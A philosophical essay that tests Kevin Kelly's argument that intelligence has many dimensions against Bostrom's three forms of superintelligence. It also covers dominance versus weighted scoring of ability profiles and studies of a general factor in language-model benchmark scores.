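# Does Bostrom's taxonomy of superintelligence answer Kevin Kelly's one-scale objection?

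## Kelly's argument that intelligence is not a single scale

Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains of interest. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* covers how people might build such a system and what could then go wrong. The central worry is that a system far more capable than people, with goals that differ from theirs, could take control from them and keep it. Many who share this worry also expect an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI that is good at designing AI builds better AI, which then does the same, so that the machines' lead over people could grow quickly.

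Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, founding editor of *Wired* and co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, thinks this picture starts from a mistake about what intelligence is. In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in the online magazine Backchannel in April 2017, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" means nothing.

One reply is that Bostrom's book had already distinguished three forms of superintelligence three years earlier. They are speed superintelligence (a system that does what a human mind can do, but much faster), collective superintelligence (a system of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any present system in many general domains) and quality superintelligence (a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter). Whether this answers Kelly depends on which of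 his claims is at issue, because he makes several of very unequal strength.

### Five assumptions and five replies

Kelly writes that the question he hears most often at his talks is whether AI will outgrow us, take our jobs and resources, and drive us extinct. He names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates among the people who take this scenario seriously. He thinks it depends on five assumptions, none supported by evidence, and he counters each with a "heresy" of his own.

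| What believers in a takeover assume | What Kelly holds instead |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Humans have no general-purpose mind, and AIs will not have one either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit any copy of human thinking in another medium |
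| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

The assumption in the top row is about how fast AI improves, while the reply is about whether intelligence is a single scale. Kelly addresses speed only later, when he discusses limits. He asked AI experts for evidence of exponential gains in performance and got none. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of a technological singularity, wrote back that AI advances level by level, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly takes this to mean that exponentially growing effort produces only steady output.

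Kelly grants that a computer with unlimited memory and time could imitate any mind. But he argues that real computers have neither, so the material a mind runs on shapes what it can think in useful time. A brain grown from human-like tissue might think as we do, but it would be very expensive, and we can already make a human in nine months. Kelly also doubts that intelligence can grow without limit. He knows of no physical quantity that is infinite, and he asks why humans could not already be near the maximum.

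### One dimension or many

Kelly's main charge is that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single scale on which every mind can be ranked. He cites Bostrom as an example, saying that *Superintelligence* graphs intelligence on a line from a small animal to a genius, though Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers multiple domains. Kelly argues that if people think of intelligence like loudness, they can easily imagine it being increased until machines are far beyond the genius end of the line.

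Kelly compares the single scale of intelligence to the ladder of evolution, the old idea that fish gave way to reptiles, reptiles to mammals and mammals to humans, each higher than the last. Biologists have discarded that idea. Kelly prefers a chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas, a disk with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Bacteria, cockroaches and humans are all on the rim, and none is more evolved than the others, because each has three billion years of unbroken successful reproduction behind it.

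The disk illustrates Kelly's view better than it supports it. It shows that living species have equally long histories, but two lineages of the same age can still differ enormously in what they can do. Kelly made this distinction himself in *A Conversation with Kevin Kelly*, an episode of the podcast Voices in AI. The host, Byron Reese, asked why taking an antibiotic is not genocide if bacteria are as evolved as we are. Kelly answered that it is a kind of genocide, but a less serious one, because species can be equally evolved without being equally complex. He added that we care more about a gorilla than about a tiny fish because the gorilla has more agency in the world. He was ranking species by complexity and agency, if not by intelligence. Yet in the 2017 essay he had doubted that we could say whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747.

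Kelly makes a better case by comparing animals. He names eight, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, and asks for their correct order from least to most intelligent, but nobody has such an order. Zoologists have found remarkable differences in how animals think, which counts against one possibility he raises, that animals do not differ in intelligence at all. Another is that they all have the same amount of some general intelligence, but if so, no one knows how to measure it. Researchers instead have many separate measures of separate abilities. A sympathetic commentator in The New Atlantis adds that dogs read human voices, faces and postures in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use tools and dogs do not, so it makes little sense to ask which of the three is the most intelligent. The commentator admits that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be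 good at others. This is the main reason to speak of general intelligence, at least in humans.

Each of these abilities is a dimension of intelligence, meaning a kind of cognitive ability, such as memory or deduction, that can vary independently of the others. A mind's ability profile is the list of its levels on all the dimensions considered. Kelly does not use that phrase, and writes instead of symphonies, ecosystems and, following the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a society of minds. With profiles, we can see why the animals he discusses are hard to rank. A squirrel, he writes, can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. It is better than us at that kind of memory and far worse at deduction, so anyone ranking the two species must first decide how much each ability counts.

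Machines also have uneven abilities. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, and a search engine holds every word on six billion web pages, which no person can do. Kelly points out that we still don't call Google superhuman, because we do many things better. He also remarks that the different kinds of thinking depend on one another, but he does not follow this up. This somewhat weakens his argument, because the more closely abilities rise and fall together, the less a single number leaves out.

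### No general-purpose minds

The other half of Kelly's case concerns the word "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the goal of many AI researchers. People assume that their own minds are general-purpose and that a machine's could be too. Kelly thinks human intelligence is a very specific kind, which evolved to keep one species alive on one planet and would sit in a corner of the space of all possible minds. In *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, an earlier and shorter statement of the view, Kelly (2015) explained that the label appeals to us because our minds can solve more kinds of problems than any others we have met. He thereby concedes a fair amount, since range is a good meaning of "general".

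Kelly then argues from engineering that no design, whether made by people or grown by nature, can be the best on every dimension at once. A mind built like a Swiss-army knife, he holds, would do many things passably and none very well. His evidence is that after two hundred years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift any person and cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. In his conversation with Reese, he called the need for trade-offs the first law of engineering. He also offered the history of the camera, which began as one kind and branched into high-speed, underwater and infrared models, though the last camera in his series, oddly, does all three.

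### What Kelly argues for and what he asserts

Kelly makes four claims in the essay without clearly separating them. He holds that intelligence has many dimensions, that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless, that no one system will beat us at everything, and that a superhuman takeover is therefore unlikely.

Kelly's examples of animals and the calculator are real evidence that intelligence has many dimensions. Some philosophers agree; *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects treating intelligence as one linear quantity.

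Kelly mostly asserts that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. His examples show that some pairs of minds, such as a squirrel and a human, have no obvious order, but not that this is true of every pair. He also argues that we lack a metric for intelligence, but people could tell hot from cold long before they had thermometers. Nor does Kelly keep to his claim. He predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He thus gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning, better at everything we do, and denies that any machine will fit it, which he could not do if the phrase were meaningless.

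So Kelly's argument depends mostly on the claim about trade-offs, which he does argue for, by analogy with engines and tools. But he never says what the trade-off in thinking would consist of, which ability has to fall when another rises, or how steeply. He says only that he sees no evidence that a mind could maximise every mode of thinking. His maxim is also about how a generalist compares with specialists, while the takeover scenario is about how it compares with people.

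Kelly's argument gives the least direct support to his conclusion about takeover. To reach it from trade-offs, he would need to assume that a system must beat people at everything, or nearly everything, before it could take control from them, and he does not state that premise. His doubts about takeover draw more on his other replies, that intelligence may have a ceiling not far above us and that thinking alone does not produce results.

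Near the end, Kelly writes that he could be wrong, and that we might discover a universal metric for intelligence or find that it is infinite in all directions. He expects AI to speed up discovery significantly. He puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero, without giving a figure, and agrees with OpenAI and others worried about the danger that engineers should build friendly AIs with values that match ours. He disagrees with them about how much the danger should shape other decisions. He compares it to an asteroid strike, which would also be a catastrophe. He thinks we should support the B612 Foundation, which works on that threat, but he would not plan cities around it.

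### What Kelly has said since

Kelly has maintained for almost ten years that intelligence has many dimensions. Over that time, his estimate of what machines can do has changed a lot, and he has become less strict about comparing minds.

Two months after the essay, Kelly was a guest on the podcast of Sam Harris, one of the worried people he had named, in the episode *Landscapes of Mind* (2017). In his conversation with Reese, he repeated that "smarter than human" has no meaning and said that all the AI that had wowed people in the previous five years reproduced only one type of cognition, perception. In a 2023 interview with the blogger Noah Smith, Noahpinion's *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, he credited AI with two of perhaps a dozen modes, perception and pattern matching, and saw no real progress on deductive reasoning. He expected thousands of specialised AIs, each better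 at its own job than a general one, and most of them smart in many things and stupid in others.

Kelly drafted *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025) as a short memo in November 2024 and posted it the following August, commenting that it still held up. The memo returns to the ladder and again describes human intelligence as a tiny spot at the edge of a galaxy of possible minds. Kelly wrote that AIs can go beyond humans in the way that whale intelligence is beyond humans. He still saw no exponential rise, only exponentially growing inputs that produced modest gains in reasoning, and he concluded that "we have time."

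Later in 2025, Kelly tried to identify the dimensions of intelligence. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, he guesses that intelligence is a compound, like water, which people thought was an element until they learned to split it. With ChatGPT's help, he drew up a table of 49 elements, coloured by how well engineers can already synthesise each one. He suspects that many of the 49 are not really distinct and that the table omits many more. He also expects everyone's current theory of intelligence, including his own, to prove "profoundly wrong". His many-dimensional view is thus an acknowledged conjecture about parts that nobody has yet identified.

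The larger shift came in 2026. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, from early that year, Kelly sorts the ingredients of a human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, world sense (a grasp of how physical things behave) and continuous learning. He writes that AI already greatly exceeds humans in knowledge reasoning, has enough world sense to drive a car better than people do, and seriously lacks the ability to keep learning on the job. *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, which he had posted by June, lists deduction among the strong skills of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, though he had found it missing three years earlier. He still suspects that enlarging these models will bring diminishing returns and that human-level creativity will take something more, but he now describes the missing abilities as unsolved research problems. Neither post argues that a system which gained them would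 have to give up something else. Without that argument, his old prediction that no one entity will surpass us across the board loses much of its basis.

Kelly expects a crowd of AIs rather than one superhuman machine. In nexxworks' *We need strategic optimism for building a better future*, an interview from April 2024 or earlier, he said that by connecting the world's computers we are building "a superintelligence at a planetary scale" that operates far beyond our own intelligence. He added that it would be weaker in other respects, perhaps speed or adaptability. *Swarm Intelligence*, a Technium post of October 2026, describes a similar system fifty years from now, in which countless small AIs, some as dim as insects and others geniuses at mathematics, form a superorganism with powers that none of its members has. Kelly thinks this likelier than a single huge AI. The swarm includes "general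 purpose everyday AIs" that run the back offices of corporations, although in 2017 he had said that no AI would have a general-purpose mind. In *New Units of Knowledge*, from November 2026, he wrote that no AI will ever be "as smart as all AIs together". This ranks any single mind below the collection without specifying a metric, which makes sense if the collection can do everything its members can do and more.

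## What Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence answer

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms in chapter 3 of his book because he finds his own definition vague. He writes that systems with very different strengths could all greatly outperform humans across many general domains, and that one could divide superintelligence in many other ways. He agrees with Kelly that superhuman ability in one narrow area is common. His first examples are bats, which interpret sonar better than people do, and calculators and chess programs. But unless he says otherwise, he uses "superintelligence" only for systems with general ability.

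### The three forms and their reach

Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

Collective intelligence is more familiar, since firms, scientific communities and whole countries already have it. To show how far it would have to grow to count as superintelligence, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If at least one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have at least 700,000 of them alive at once.

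Bostrom explains quality superintelligence with two comparisons. Other animals lack complex language and can barely plan for the long term, and neither slowness nor poor organisation fully explains why. Some people have a narrow deficit, such as congenital amusia, which leaves them unable to recognise a simple tune though they are normal in most other ways. He infers that some human talents depend on specialised brain circuits, and that there may be talents no human has because we lack the circuits for them. He thinks we would become superintelligent if we gained new circuits as useful as those for language.

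Bostrom expects machines to reach these forms because of their advantages in hardware and software. AI Impacts, a research group, reprinted his list of these advantages as *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The main hardware figures date from 2014.

| | Human brain | Electronic machine |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one basic element | about 200 cycles a second | about 2 billion cycles a second |
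| Speed of internal signals | at most 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Largest volume that a signal can cross and recross in 10 milliseconds | 0.11 cubic metres | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet |
| Number of elements | just under 100 billion neurons | expandable up to very high physical limits |

On the software side, people could copy and edit a digital mind, and its copies could share memories and a common goal.

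Bostrom then says the three forms differ in their direct reach, meaning what each can do by itself. Speed superintelligence does best at long chains of steps that must happen in order, and collective superintelligence does best where work can be divided or needs many perspectives. Quality superintelligence might solve problems that the other two could not solve in practice. Bostrom calls it the most capable form only "in some vague sense", and says there may be no definite ordering of the three. He therefore does not place superintelligent systems themselves on a single scale.

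The three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to build the others. Humans have the same indirect reach if we can eventually build any of them, though we would take longer. Equal indirect reach therefore cannot show that one mind is smarter than another. It does weaken Kelly's point that specialists beat generalists, because a generalist that can build specialists can use their abilities. Kelly similarly recommends that, for the hardest problems, people invent a new kind of thinking and combine it with their own.

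### The reply to Kelly

A blogger who goes by Kaura used only the speed form from this taxonomy against Kelly in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. The post is undated, but it also answers a follow-up to Kelly's essay that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel published in July 2017. The computer scientist Edward Felten's reply to Kelly does not use the taxonomy.

The case for Bostrom is stronger when all three forms are considered. He described three different ways to surpass humans, matched them to different tasks and declined to rank them, although Kelly accuses him of treating intelligence as a single scale, like loudness. He defined each form by what a system can do, without using a unit of intelligence. A defender can say that "smarter than humans" has a clear meaning if even one of these systems is possible.

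Speed superintelligence supports this best. It has all of a person's abilities and runs them faster, so we can call it an improvement without deciding how to weigh memory against deduction. Kelly's claim about trade-offs also doesn't apply to it, since no ability has to get worse for another to improve. If doing the same work much faster counts as doing it better, such a system would be better than us at everything we do, which Kelly says no single entity will be.

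Kelly's best answer is his claim that only tissue like ours can think as we do at a useful speed. Bostrom accepts part of the premise. He writes in an endnote that an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time could in principle carry out any computation, and that what matters is performance with finite memory and in reasonable time. They disagree about what silicon can do within those limits.

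The figures for neurons and processors do not settle this, because a fast component does not guarantee fast thought. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* gives the example of the A100, a chip built for AI. It runs at 1.41 billion cycles a second but needs about 4.5 microseconds to complete any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network. A neuron firing 200 times a second fires every five milliseconds, so by this measure the chip is about a thousand times faster, rather than ten million. A large model also needs many multiplications in sequence for each word it writes. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the comparison of transistors and neurons as a point about what is physically possible in principle.

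A fast mind would also have to wait for the results of experiments. Kelly argues that nobody can work out how cells age by thinking alone, because finding the answer takes many experiments. Bostrom's emulation could finish a thesis in an afternoon only if the thesis required no laboratory work. This limits what speed would achieve, but it does not make the comparison with humans meaningless.

### Whether trade-offs rule out a superhuman generalist

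Hoel gave Kelly's claim about trade-offs a more formal basis in *superintelligence is a free lunch*. He cites David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no problem-solving method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose someone sees the binary digits 1, 1, 1, 1 and must guess the next. If every sequence is equally likely, guessing 1 and guessing 0 are each right half the time. Guessing 1 does better only in a world where patterns tend to continue.

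We live in such a world, so the theorem does not settle the matter. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made this argument in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), after the AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem to deny that general intelligence exists. Yudkowsky answered that human brains work much better than other primates' brains in a very wide range of environments, including the Moon, which evolution never prepared them for.

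Hoel grants that the theorem covers all possible problems without weighting them by likelihood, so he relies on a looser principle, that a gain in one area usually means a loss in another. He argues by analogy that no organism could be the fittest in every environment, because it would have to resist heat better than deep-sea vent bacteria and also hunt better than a pack of orcas. Similarly, he argues, no single brain or neural network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor immense numbers and also plan world domination.

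Hoel's imagined organism has to meet a very high bar, beating every specialist at its own speciality. A machine that threatened people would have to beat only people, and only at the things that decide the contest. Kaura notes that tardigrades, which are tiny and very tough animals, may survive disasters that would kill us, but we can still clear them from a square kilometre if we want to.

Kaura also argues that the human brain is subject to many constraints a machine could avoid. It has to save energy, shed heat and fit through the birth canal, and evolution shaped it more for life in groups than for science. In most people, different mental abilities also rise together, which is hard to reconcile with Hoel's picture of sliders, where raising one ability mostly lowers others. Kaura then uses speed superintelligence to argue that even if humans have the best possible balance of abilities,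 a machine could have the same balance and run orders of magnitude faster.

That last reply is sound, because a trade-off holds for a given budget of time and computing power, and a faster machine has a larger budget. Kaura accepts that limits exist and shows only that they need not be near the human level. In a later note to his essay, Hoel still calls true superintelligence impossible, but he acknowledges that single systems now do very well at several tasks and expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime.

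### Many minds and better minds

A collective gains only on work that can be divided, and even a small indivisible part limits the gain sharply. Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, if a share *p* of a task can be split among *n* workers and the rest must be done in order, the group works 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one worker. With 90% of the task divisible and 1,000 workers, the group is 1 / (0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times as fast. Adding more workers can never raise that figure above 10, and the formula ignores the time spent coordinating them. A single worker who was 1,000 times as fast would finish the whole task 1,000 times as fast, because the speedup would also apply to the part that can't be divided.

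MegaEarth may therefore be less impressive than it sounds, even with 700,000 geniuses. In 2014 the researcher Katja Grace ran an online reading group on Bostrom's book. A participant called PhilGoetz objected that we have perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as the eighteenth century had, but not a thousand Mozarts. Using four lists of major advances, he had calculated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed poor organisation. Another participant, who had worked on graphene, thought that earlier scientists had already done the easy experiments. These were informal comments, but on either explanation, progress would grow much more slowly than the number of minds.

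Kelly grants that machines as a class can outdo any person physically, and denies only that one machine can. A collective superintelligence made up of organised specialists would have the range of the class, so whether his prediction holds depends on whether the collective counts as one entity. Bostrom has changed his view on this. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) he excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. By 2014 he allowed loosely connected groups to qualify, and suggested that a collective could become a single mind, and so a quality superintelligence, if its members grew integrated enough.

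Kelly's question returns with quality superintelligence, because "vastly qualitatively smarter" needs a standard. Bostrom requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as superior to us as we are to elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Kelly denies that anyone can rank such animals by intelligence. Bostrom partly anticipates this objection, remarking that a zebrafish's intelligence suits its needs excellently and that he is concerned with "performance on humanly relevant complex cognitive tasks". Choosing these tasks makes the comparison meaningful, since people do outperform chimpanzees at language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning, but it also favours minds like ours.

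Even once the tasks are fixed, no one knows how to measure whether a machine is as far above us as we are above a chimpanzee. Bostrom calls quality a somewhat murky concept and points out that we have no experience of anything above the best humans. His most useful suggestion is to look for problems that one mind can solve and another cannot, however many helpers it has. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hacks could have matched *In Search of Lost Time*, which one genius wrote. The test works well when one mind solves everything the other does and more, but if each solves problems the other cannot, someone still has to decide which problems matter.

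### Ways of being better and kinds of ability

Bostrom and Kelly are mostly classifying different things. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes for the reading group, suggested that Bostrom's chapter is really about the ways intelligence can be better. A baker can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. Kelly is in effect asking how to compare a baker who excels at bread with one who excels at wedding cakes. Even if either baker became faster, hired help or improved, we still would not know how much bread should count against cake.

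The taxonomy does not replace Kelly's dimensions of intelligence, because a machine could be faster at deduction, better at deduction, or faster at deduction and worse at remembering faces. Grace doubted that "collective" is a separate way of being better, since it seems to be a means of working faster or doing better things. She also saw no obvious way to multiply the quality of a mind by some factor, because there are different ways to improve it, which is consistent with Kelly's view.

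The taxonomy also would not have told Kelly much he had not considered. His essay lists 26 possible minds that are superior to ours in some way. The first is like a human mind but faster, which he calls the easiest to imagine, much as Bostrom calls speed superintelligence the easiest form to analyse. The third is a global supermind made of millions of dumb minds working together. Another is a mind that could create a greater mind, which could then create an even greater one. Kelly thinks the variety of these minds will lead us to replace the word "superhuman" with a richer vocabulary, but "greater" is also a comparison of the kind he calls meaningless.

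### The line from mouse to Einstein

Kelly's complaint about Bostrom's graph is partly fair. Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* has a drawing of a line marked with a mouse, a chimp, a village idiot and Einstein, with an arrow for AI. Bostrom took the idea from Yudkowsky, whose essay *My Childhood Role Model* has a similar line that extends far past Einstein. Yudkowsky drew his line to attack the everyday scale, which puts a genius at the top. He argued that the village idiot and Einstein have the same brain parts, so their brain designs are much closer to each other than to a chimpanzee's. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be way off to the right.

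Two brains can differ greatly in design without either ranking higher, so Yudkowsky's argument supports the spacing of the marks on the line better than it supports ranking minds on a single line. Bostrom uses the drawing only to warn that an AI that has long seemed dumb might quickly go from less intelligent than the dullest person to more intelligent than the cleverest.

Kelly also overlooks an endnote in which Bostrom writes that the picture shows ability as one-dimensional only "to keep the drawing simple", and that one could instead draw a cognitive ability profile as a surface in many dimensions. As far as the drawing goes, Bostrom had answered the objection three years before Kelly made it.

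Yet the rest of chapter 4 relies on a single level more than the endnote suggests. Bostrom plots a system's capability against time, with one horizontal line for a typical adult and a higher one for humanity's combined ability. *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's notes on the chapter, treats the curve as probably an example rather than a forecast, but even an example needs a quantity on its vertical axis. Bostrom also imagines a machine that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding, thinks much faster than an adult and remembers much more, but knows much less. He writes that the net effect is perhaps a system roughly equal to a human in general problem-solving. That requires weighing speed and memory against knowledge, and he doesn't say how much each should count.

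With a full ability profile, a machine would pass people at different tasks at different times, perhaps years apart. Bostrom allows for some of this in another endnote, saying that a system may not reach a baseline at a sharply defined point. Others had already objected to treating intelligence as one thing that a project could raise. In his review *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Miles Brundage quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who wrote in July 2014 that "intelligence" is just our name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules.

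Bostrom's definition of superintelligence withstands Kelly's objection better than his graph does. It requires a system to greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains of interest, and that comparison can be made one domain at a time, without combining the results into a single score. "Virtually" and "of interest" leave room for argument about which domains count. But a machine that far exceeded humans in half of them and trailed in the rest would not qualify, however high its average.

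## Whether one mind can be smarter than another without a single scale

Kelly argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is meaningless. That inference needs another premise, that people can compare two minds only on a single scale. Edward Felten rejected this premise in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

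Felten's example is centre field, a baseball position that calls for running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and telling balls from strikes. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and is therefore a better centre fielder than he is, however the skills are weighted. Felten took no position on whether intelligence has one dimension or many. If it has many, he expected a long period in which machines lead in some dimensions and people in others, with machines gradually overtaking us.

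A reader commented below the post that we know which skills make up centre fielding and can measure them objectively, and asked whether we can do the same for intelligence. This is a good objection, because baseball's rules and final score determine which skills matter, and there is no such game for minds in general. But the objection concerns how we could know that a machine had surpassed us in every respect. The claim that it had done so could still be meaningful, and even true, before anyone had a complete list of the skills that make up intelligence.

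On 1 April 2017, before Kelly's essay appeared, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues parodied this kind of argument in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* by "proving" that no machine can be larger than a person. One of their seven proofs is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, because it could refer to height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times the square of height, and any machine will surely be larger than us on some measures and smaller on others. In a footnote, they concede that lamp posts exceed us "in narrow dimensions", much as Kelly concedes that calculators do. Max Tegmark, whom Kelly names among the people worried about AI, was a co-author.

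The joke works because a cargo ship is larger than a person on every measure anyone would think to use, so people can meaningfully compare the two without agreeing on a metric. But size is an easy case, because geometry relates its measures to each other. If a body doubles in length and keeps its shape, its volume goes up eightfold. Memory and deduction aren't related so strictly. We also know that cargo ships exist, whereas Kelly doubts that anyone can build their mental equivalent.

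### Comparing minds with and without weights

Felten's comparison relies on dominance. One ability profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The alternative is a weighted score, a single number found by multiplying the level on each dimension by a weight and adding the results. For three dimensions with levels x₁, x₂ and x₃, and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

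The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Machine A | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 |
| Machine B | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 |

Machine B dominates the human because its lead, 20w₁ + 15w₂ + 10w₃, is positive under any non-negative weights. Machine A wins under equal weights but does not dominate. If the third ability has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, A scores 92.5 − 62.5*w*, which falls below the human's 60 once *w* exceeds 0.52. Anyone who gives the third ability more weight than that will rank A below the human, and the scores in the table are no evidence against that weighting.

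Which of the two machines ranks higher also depends on the weights, since A beats B only when *w* is below about 0.27. But B beats the human under any weighting. Kelly would have to show that no machine like B is possible before he could call "smarter than humans" meaningless.

Dominance also requires less measurement than a weighted score, because it depends only on which mind is ahead on each ability. A weighted score depends on the size of each lead as well, and therefore on the units used to measure each ability.

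Dominance becomes rarer as the number of abilities being compared grows. Suppose two minds are equally likely to lead on each of *n* abilities, independently of the others. The chance that one mind leads on all of them, and so dominates the other, is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one in four for three abilities, but about one in 280 trillion for the 49 elements in Kelly's periodic table of cognition. Kelly's doubts would be well founded if abilities were this independent, but they are much weaker if abilities tend to rise together.

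Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" falls between the two methods. It sets no explicit weights, but it depends on a list of domains, and how people divide that list can have the same effect as weighting. Suppose machine A leads in the first two of three abilities. If we split the first into twenty branches of mathematics, A leads in 21 domains out of 22. If we split the third into twenty instead, A leads in only 2 out of 22.

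### The case that any overall score is arbitrary

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make the strongest current case on Kelly's side in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026). They imagine a model that lists all types of mental task, assigns each a weight, and uses a formula to turn a system's results into one number. Model X might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but they argue that there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

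They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They see no non-arbitrary way to count and weigh the many possible goals and environments. Using humans as the standard doesn't help, because we can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in our heads, yet we still consider ourselves generally intelligent.

This is a strong argument against a precise overall score, but it doesn't affect dominance. Models X and Y could give machine B different leads over the human, but both would put it ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel rely on this kind of agreement when they say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

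They also predict that AI will keep a strange mix of strengths and gaps. Because AI systems have a different architecture from ours and did not evolve under the pressures that shaped animals, the two philosophers expect people to keep outperforming them at some things. They think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats us at virtually every intellectual task. A different architecture is a good reason to expect a different profile, but that profile need not fall below ours anywhere, just as Machine B's profile is uneven but above the human's throughout.

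Their view also counts against dismissing AI because of its odd mistakes. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

### Whether abilities rise together

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2023 that intelligence is a fuzzy but usable concept, like strength, because people who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. Scores on the maths and verbal sections of the SAT, an American college-entrance test, correlate at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

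A reply on the forum LessWrong compared IQ to a "football quotient" that adds up dribbling, shooting and other skills. This quotient would be a fairly good guide to footballers, even though two players with the same score could be good at different things. It would be a poor guide to GPT-4, which could do very well on a written test about football but could not play. The writer thought people have a general factor of intelligence largely because nearly all of us have the same basic mental equipment. AI systems can differ much more, so there is no good answer to whether GPT-3 or a self-driving car is smarter. A commenter responded that most progress in AI had come from more computation and data, and that these might play the same role in machines as the general factor does in people.

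A general factor is a statistical summary of how much scores on different cognitive tests rise and fall together. Researchers usually look for the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. In people, it typically captures 40–60% of that variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

Language models have a general factor too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) analysed scores on benchmarks (standard AI tests) and found that one component captured about half of the variation. A much weaker component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they were better at working as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks from different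 categories (0.68) as between those from the same category (0.79).

Several 2026 studies found a larger share. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put it at almost 70% and detected up to three factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Krakauer collected scores from technical reports and outside evaluations.

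| Study | Models | Tests | Variation captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of a model separately | 12 | 79.4% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary rises with shoe size because both increase with age. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. Removing the effect of date cut the factor's share of the tests' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimates are uncertain enough that the true fall could be zero. Krakauer's figure fell from 90% to 77%. Even after allowing for release date, a model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others.

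Krakauer thinks models are nevertheless becoming more specialised. In his data, one factor captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. This is weak evidence, because the later group has only four models. He also found that seven of the ten correlations between tests turned negative after he subtracted the general factor, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction explains most of this pattern, which resembles the trade-offs Kelly expects. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, the remainders must roughly cancel out, which by itself gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

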